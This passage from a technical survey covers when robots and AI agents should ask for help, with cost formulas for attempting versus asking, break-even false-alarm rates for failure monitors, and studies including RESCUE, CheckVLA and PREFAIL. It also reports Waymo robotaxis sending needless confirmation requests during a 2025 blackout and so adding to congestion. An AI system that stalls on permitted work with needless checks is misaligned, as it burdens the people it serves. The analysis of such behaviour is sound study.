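| First request in a failed attempt | Step 5.6 | Step 7.9 |

Step labels suit a task like carrying a glass cup, where a late request for help is useless, while whole-attempt labels suit an owner who would rather lose a few attempts than answer needless requests. When objects were in new places and some objects were new, the version trained on step labels detected only 43% of the steps that needed help, and the version trained on whole-attempt labels detected 10%.

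The threshold on average entropy described earlier came from conformal prediction. When the researchers set it from step labels, it led to at least one request for help in every attempt, including the successful ones. Conformal prediction's guarantee limits missed requests but not needless ones.

INSIGHT signals only that help is needed, not whether the person should answer a question or take the controls. Karli and colleagues also compared the requests with labels rather than measuring how many attempts a helper could have saved.

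### The burden of requests on people

Helpers usually have something else to do. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Interruptions in the middle made them slower, more anxious and more prone to errors. In another study it reviews, people found robots less usable when the robots interrupted them with questions. Many roboticists therefore try to minimize requests.

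But if a robot never asks for help, people have to watch it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. They could steer it past trouble by placing points on a map, and had to check its object labels at the same time. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts whenever the robot stopped moving or stopped finding new ground, and one with learned alerts.

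The program behind the learned alerts trained on 134 simulated missions. Training rewarded alerts that led to progress and penalised needless ones. The program also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make if a person intervened. It sent most of its alerts when the robot was likely to stay stuck, and sent more when help was likely to work.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
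|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest without alerts, because people had to keep checking on the robot. Even the learned alerts came about once every 56 seconds, which would be too often for someone cooking dinner. Participants did not rate the learned alerts as significantly more useful than the fixed rule's, or trust the robot more. Spot's navigation software is not a foundation model, so the study is evidence about people rather than about VLAs.

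The person helping may be a poor judge of when to step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices and experts were about equally confident in their interventions, averaging 7.0 and 6.8, while people with some experience averaged 4.2. Yet the novices' interventions worked less well than those of experienced operators, and in some scenarios the robot did better on its own. Only 19 people gave ratings, seven of them novices. More help did not always lead to more success in Huang and colleagues' simulated handoffs either.

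### Whether stated confidence helps people step in

A robot can report its confidence and let the person decide whether to take over, instead of asking for help. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* tested this with 155 people, who could drive a simulated robot past craters themselves or let it drive. Before each task, the robot might describe its confidence in words, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Accurate reports reduced failures. But some participants unknowingly received random reports, and people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. An overconfident robot could therefore lead a person to leave it in control when it needs help.

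*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared good and bad self-assessment, though in image classifiers rather than robots. Participants worked with two classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One used the probability of its chosen label to decide when to ask for help. The other used a separate network trained on whether past labels had been right, much as SAFE learns from recorded successes and failures. People trusted the second classifier about 40% more, and teams using it performed about 5% better. Each of the two rounds had only eight participants, all recruited at the researchers' laboratory.

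A robot can also display its confidence about what the person wants. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), people guided a robot arm towards an object while the robot tried to infer which object they meant. They were more likely to let go of the controls when a screen showed the probability the robot gave to each object. This helps only with doubt about what the person wants. A robot may be 95% sure that someone wants the red cup and still have only a 60% chance of fetching it, so a display with a single "confidence" figure needs to specify which probability this is.

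## What overestimates and underestimates cost

Whether a 60% chance of fetching the cup is good enough depends on how bad a failure would be and how much trouble it is for someone to help. An owner who can put rough numbers on both can work out when the robot should try by itself and how much harm or trouble results from a wrong estimate of its chances.

### When to attempt and when to ask

Suppose the cup is glass. Success is worth 1, a failure costs 4, and help costs 0.5 but ensures success. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth, on average,

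p · 1 − (1 − p) · 4 = 5p − 4,

which is more than 0.5 only if p is above 90%. In general, if a failure costs L and help costs h, the robot should make the attempt when

p > 1 − h / (1 + L).

If the cup is plastic and dropping it loses only 0.5, the threshold falls to 67%. If the cup is glass and nobody can help, the robot can only try or decline. Declining is worth 0, so the robot should try whenever its chance of success is above 80%.

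A robot with a 90% threshold might make these decisions:

| Reported chance | True chance | Decision | Average result | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 70% | Attempts | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 97% | Asks | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 92% | Attempts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 85% | 50% | Asks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A wrong estimate causes a loss only if it and the true chance are on opposite sides of the 90% threshold. The loss is then five times the distance between the true chance and 90%. The expected calibration error does not depend on this threshold. The last estimate in the table is 35 percentage points too high and causes no loss, while the first is 22 points too high and causes the largest loss.

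With these values, a robot can lose up to 4.5 from an overestimate and at most 0.5 from an underestimate. Underestimates can still cause a larger total loss if they are common. A robot that needlessly asks for help with three tasks it would complete 97% of the time loses 1.05, slightly more than it loses from one overestimate in the first row.

### RESCUE: what could still save an attempt

The rule above applies before the robot moves. During an attempt, a monitor's alarm is useful only if the robot or its owner can still do something that improves the outcome. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this by going back to moments in simulated attempts and trying different responses:

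1. A VLA attempts a task. Every eight or ten steps, the software saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy.
2. The software returns to a saved moment and restarts the attempt from there at least four times, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements.
3. In some of these branches, the VLA simply continues. In others, the arm first follows a fixed recovery script: it pauses, lowers and opens the gripper if it was closed, and pulls back. The VLA then resumes control.
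4. The software counts how many branches succeed in the time that was left in the original attempt.

A moment counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. With 16 branches, that requires at least ten successes. The study covered 1,562 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches.

The main tests used LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions, where OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures included a saved moment from which the VLA could recover by simply continuing. That number rose to 34 if the VLA could also run the recovery script. In the other 32, neither response was good enough at any saved moment.

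The 14 cases depended on luck. When the researchers removed the random disturbances, continuing never led to success, because the VLA repeated the movements that had failed. The script still produced recoverable moments in 31 of the 61 failures they could check without the disturbances.

The same script did not help every policy. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures had a recoverable moment whether the robot ran the script or continued. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the script did worse than continuing. With the script, recoverable failures fell from 50 to 43 out of 51 at one noise level, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 at a higher one. A script that drops the cup and backs away can rescue a stuck arm, but it wastes time if the arm was about to correct itself.

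### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even when an attempt is recoverable, interrupting it may not be worthwhile. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out when it is worthwhile to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again at every alarm. They assign a penalty of 1 to each reset and a small penalty c to each step of robot time.

A failed attempt ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time:

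saving = c · (length of the failed attempt − time of the alarm).

A false alarm makes the owner pay for a reset and a new attempt, minus the time the original attempt would still have taken:

cost of a false alarm = 1 + C − c · (length of the successful attempt − time of the alarm).

Here C is the average cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor, including any resets and further attempts. If a share F of attempts fails, C satisfies

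C = average cost of one attempt + F · (1 + C),

because each failure leads to a reset and another fresh start. If the monitor catches a share q of the failures, its savings and costs balance at a false-alarm rate of

f* = [F / (1 − F)] · q · saving / cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a robot fails in 10% of its attempts, and its monitor catches 80% of those failures, on average at step 110 of a possible 220. Successful attempts last 110 steps, and false alarms come at step 50. A full-length attempt costs as much as a reset, so c is 1/220.

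In 1,000 attempts, the monitor catches 80 of the 100 failures and saves half a reset on each, or 40 resets in total. The average attempt lasts 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 220 = 121 steps, equivalent to 0.55 resets. C is therefore (0.55 + 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.72, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1 + 0.72 − 60/220 = 1.45 resets. The 40 resets saved would offset 40 / 1.45, or about 28, false alarms in the 900 successful attempts, a rate of 3.1%. A monitor set to the common target of 5% would waste more than it saved.

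### Why good detection did not pay

RESCUE's main tests made alarms even harder to justify, because time was cheaper than in this example. A typical successful attempt cost only a tenth of a reset. One of the monitors raised an alarm when the robot's hand had barely moved for a while. The researchers set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on one set of attempts and then tested it on others:

| On LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
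|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures caught | 88% | 52% |
| Average time of those alarms | Step 133 | Step 129 |
| False-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even rate for this monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Break-even rate for a perfect, instant monitor | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, acting on the alarms added 0.084 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%. Even a monitor that detected every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it gave false alarms on no more than about one in 30 successful attempts.

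Other monitors fell short for different reasons. One modelled on SAFE, which reads the VLA's internal activations, ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate at 5% produced a rate of 26.5% on new tasks. Another measured how much π0.5's proposed movements varied. It raised false alarms on only 2.3% of successes, but it caught too few failures early enough to outweigh those false alarms.

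None of the monitors clearly beat never intervening in the main tests, although most looked good by the usual measures. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, while the comparison of costs was favourable in none of 15. The contrast is large, but the counts overlap, so they don't represent 15 independent experiments.

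This is again partly because failed attempts last longer. Every failure in the study ran until time was up, so the length of a finished attempt was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly (an AUROC of 1). When the researchers used only an early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the monitor in the table fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A rule that stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168, without using any sensor data, came close to breaking even and did better than that monitor.

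Alarms helped more when failures were common. In three of six evaluations with the weakened policies, using the SAFE-style monitor took fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in an evaluation where 34% of attempts failed. As a robot improves, there are fewer failures for a monitor to catch and more successes it can interrupt.

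Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a similar problem in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Their failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94. When it expected a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. If this rescues a share r of the attempts that would have failed and ruins a share b of those that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

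F · r − (1 − F) · b,

which is positive only when F is greater than b / (r + b). On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell by 26 percentage points because the interruptions ruined many attempts and rescued few. In a simulated household where about 89% of attempts failed, a pilot test found that the interruptions rescued 12% of failing attempts and ruined 56% of successful ones. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and in the full test the best version raised success by 2.8 points.

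### When more alarms are justified

RESCUE's result depends on which losses it counts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the weight given to time from 0.05 to 0.5 resets per successful attempt, and the monitor in the table still caused a net loss with OpenVLA-OFT. But they tested only in simulation, where a failure wastes time and breaks nothing, and they note that real hardware may add damage and other losses.

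Damage can greatly change how many false alarms are worth accepting. Suppose that in the earlier example one failure in five breaks a glass, always in the second half of the attempt, and that a broken glass is as bad as ten resets. Catching a failure halfway then saves 0.5 resets in time and an average of 2 resets' worth of glass. Each false alarm also does more harm than before, equal to 1.67 resets, because it leads to a new attempt that might break a glass. The highest false-alarm rate worth accepting still rises from 3.1% to about 13%. If a failure could injure someone, the owner might accept many more false alarms than that, or not use the robot for the task.

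A less burdensome response to alarms has a similar effect. In the example without broken glass, a person could check the camera image after each alarm and stop the robot only if something is wrong. If each check counts as 0.1 resets and the person always judges correctly, catching a failure saves 0.4 resets and a false alarm wastes 0.1. The owner could then tolerate false alarms on about 36% of successful attempts. In RESCUE, running the recovery script instead of resetting the scene cut the extra burden of acting on alarms to between a third and a thirteenth of what it was with resets, but this was not enough to show a benefit in the main tests.

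### Correcting a movement in time

A robot can also respond by changing its next movements without starting over. Many VLAs plan a stretch of movement and carry it out before looking at the scene again. If the cup slips just after the robot has chosen a five-second movement, the arm may keep moving for most of that time with an empty gripper. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that predicts what the cameras should see if the planned movements work. When the images differ too much from the prediction, the VLA replaces the rest of the plan while the arm is still moving.

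The researchers counted an alarm as timely only if it came after something had visibly gone wrong and early enough for the new movements to begin while a repair was still possible. They found this deadline by restarting simulated attempts and testing a fixed set of repairs, so a better repair might still work after it.

In simulated kitchens where the researchers pushed objects or disturbed the robot, the monitor gave a timely alarm for 77.9% of failures, with a false-alarm target of 5%. A version that predicted the images without knowing the planned movements did so for only 48.6%. Knowing the plan helps because a gripper moving away from the shelf is normal if the robot has just put the cup down, but can be a sign of failure if the robot was supposed to be carrying the cup.

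The test also shows that checking only a VLA's own confidence can miss many failures. In 25% of undisturbed attempts, the VLA showed high confidence in its movements when it chose them, but the monitor later detected a high risk. These attempts accounted for 48% of all failures.

The repair rescued 16.9% of the disturbed attempts that would otherwise have failed and ruined 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. By Vasudev and colleagues' formula, it raises the success rate when more than about 14% of the attempts that trigger it would otherwise fail. This threshold is much lower than the household agent's 82% because the repair ruins so few good attempts. The complete system succeeded in 36.1% of standard tasks, compared with 27.6% for a version that made new plans about as often but at regular intervals. Better timing accounted for 3.9 points of the difference, and changes to the repair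 and the robot's memory accounted for the rest. All of these tests were run in simulation.

The deadline for a useful alarm can be very short. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured it for an arm that carries a box on a flat tray at full speed. If the arm changes direction too quickly, the box slides off, and after a certain point even an emergency stop can't prevent this. They found that point, in simulation and on a real UR5 arm, by repeating the same movement and stopping it at different steps. If the box fell at step 80, they would first stop the arm at step 40. If that saved the box, they would try step 60 next, and if not, step 20. Halving the interval each time finds the last safe moment in about seven tries.

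Their monitor tracks how the box moves relative to the tray. They counted a correct warning that came too late as a false alarm. In cross-validation on 254 real movements, one version caught 98.5% of failures, and 94.4% of its alarms were correct and in time. On average, these alarms came 93% of the way to the deadline, so the arm could do most of the safe part of the movement first. The versions of FAIL-Detect that they tested raised an alarm on every movement, probably because fast motion looked unfamiliar whether or not the box was slipping.

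Shangguan and colleagues also used the risk score to control the arm's speed. In one real example, the arm should have finished in 1.2 seconds but dropped the box after 0.86. When it slowed down as the risk rose, it kept hold of the box and finished in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. The correct warning added a tenth of a second, and a needless one would add about as little, so the owner could tolerate many false alarms. But this is one movement with one object, and few household tasks allow such a simple remedy.

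### Misjudged ability on the road

Cars provide well-documented examples of both overestimates and underestimates outside the laboratory. These cases illustrate the consequences of such errors but do not show how often a VLA would make them, because the cars are not household robots run by VLAs and the public reports do not include success estimates.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and includes software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes crashes in which this software either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the software might have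 made a difference in three of them.

These drivers may have left the car in control because they received no sign that it could no longer see properly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, raises this possibility and asks how FSD tells drivers to take over. The investigation was still open then, so NHTSA had not yet decided whether the software was defective.

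A robot can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded road in San Antonio with a 40-mph speed limit. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the car slowed down but drove into the water, which swept it away. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow without stopping on faster roads even after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. In terms of the rule for attempting a task, the software proceeded despite some evidence of danger.

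Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Until it had a permanent solution, it restricted driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). In November 2026, several robotaxis in San Francisco still could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). A car that stops before deep water may have judged its ability correctly, but it can still block the road. It causes less disruption if it declines to go on while it can still turn round or park.

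Asking for help can also cause problems when many robots do it at once. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they made so many requests that it created a backlog and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

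Many of these requests were probably needless, since the cars already had a rule for dark signals and Waymo later changed the software to make the cars more decisive. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. In the formula for attempting or asking, h, the penalty for asking for help, had risen because each car had to wait longer for an answer. If L, the penalty for failure, is 4 as above, raising h from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the threshold for acting alone from 90% to 70%. With a fixed threshold, the cars would keep sending requests to helpers who could no longer answer in time. But if a failure at a dark intersection could kill someone, L is so large that the threshold would hardly move, and the better remedy is to have more helpers or fewer cars on the road.
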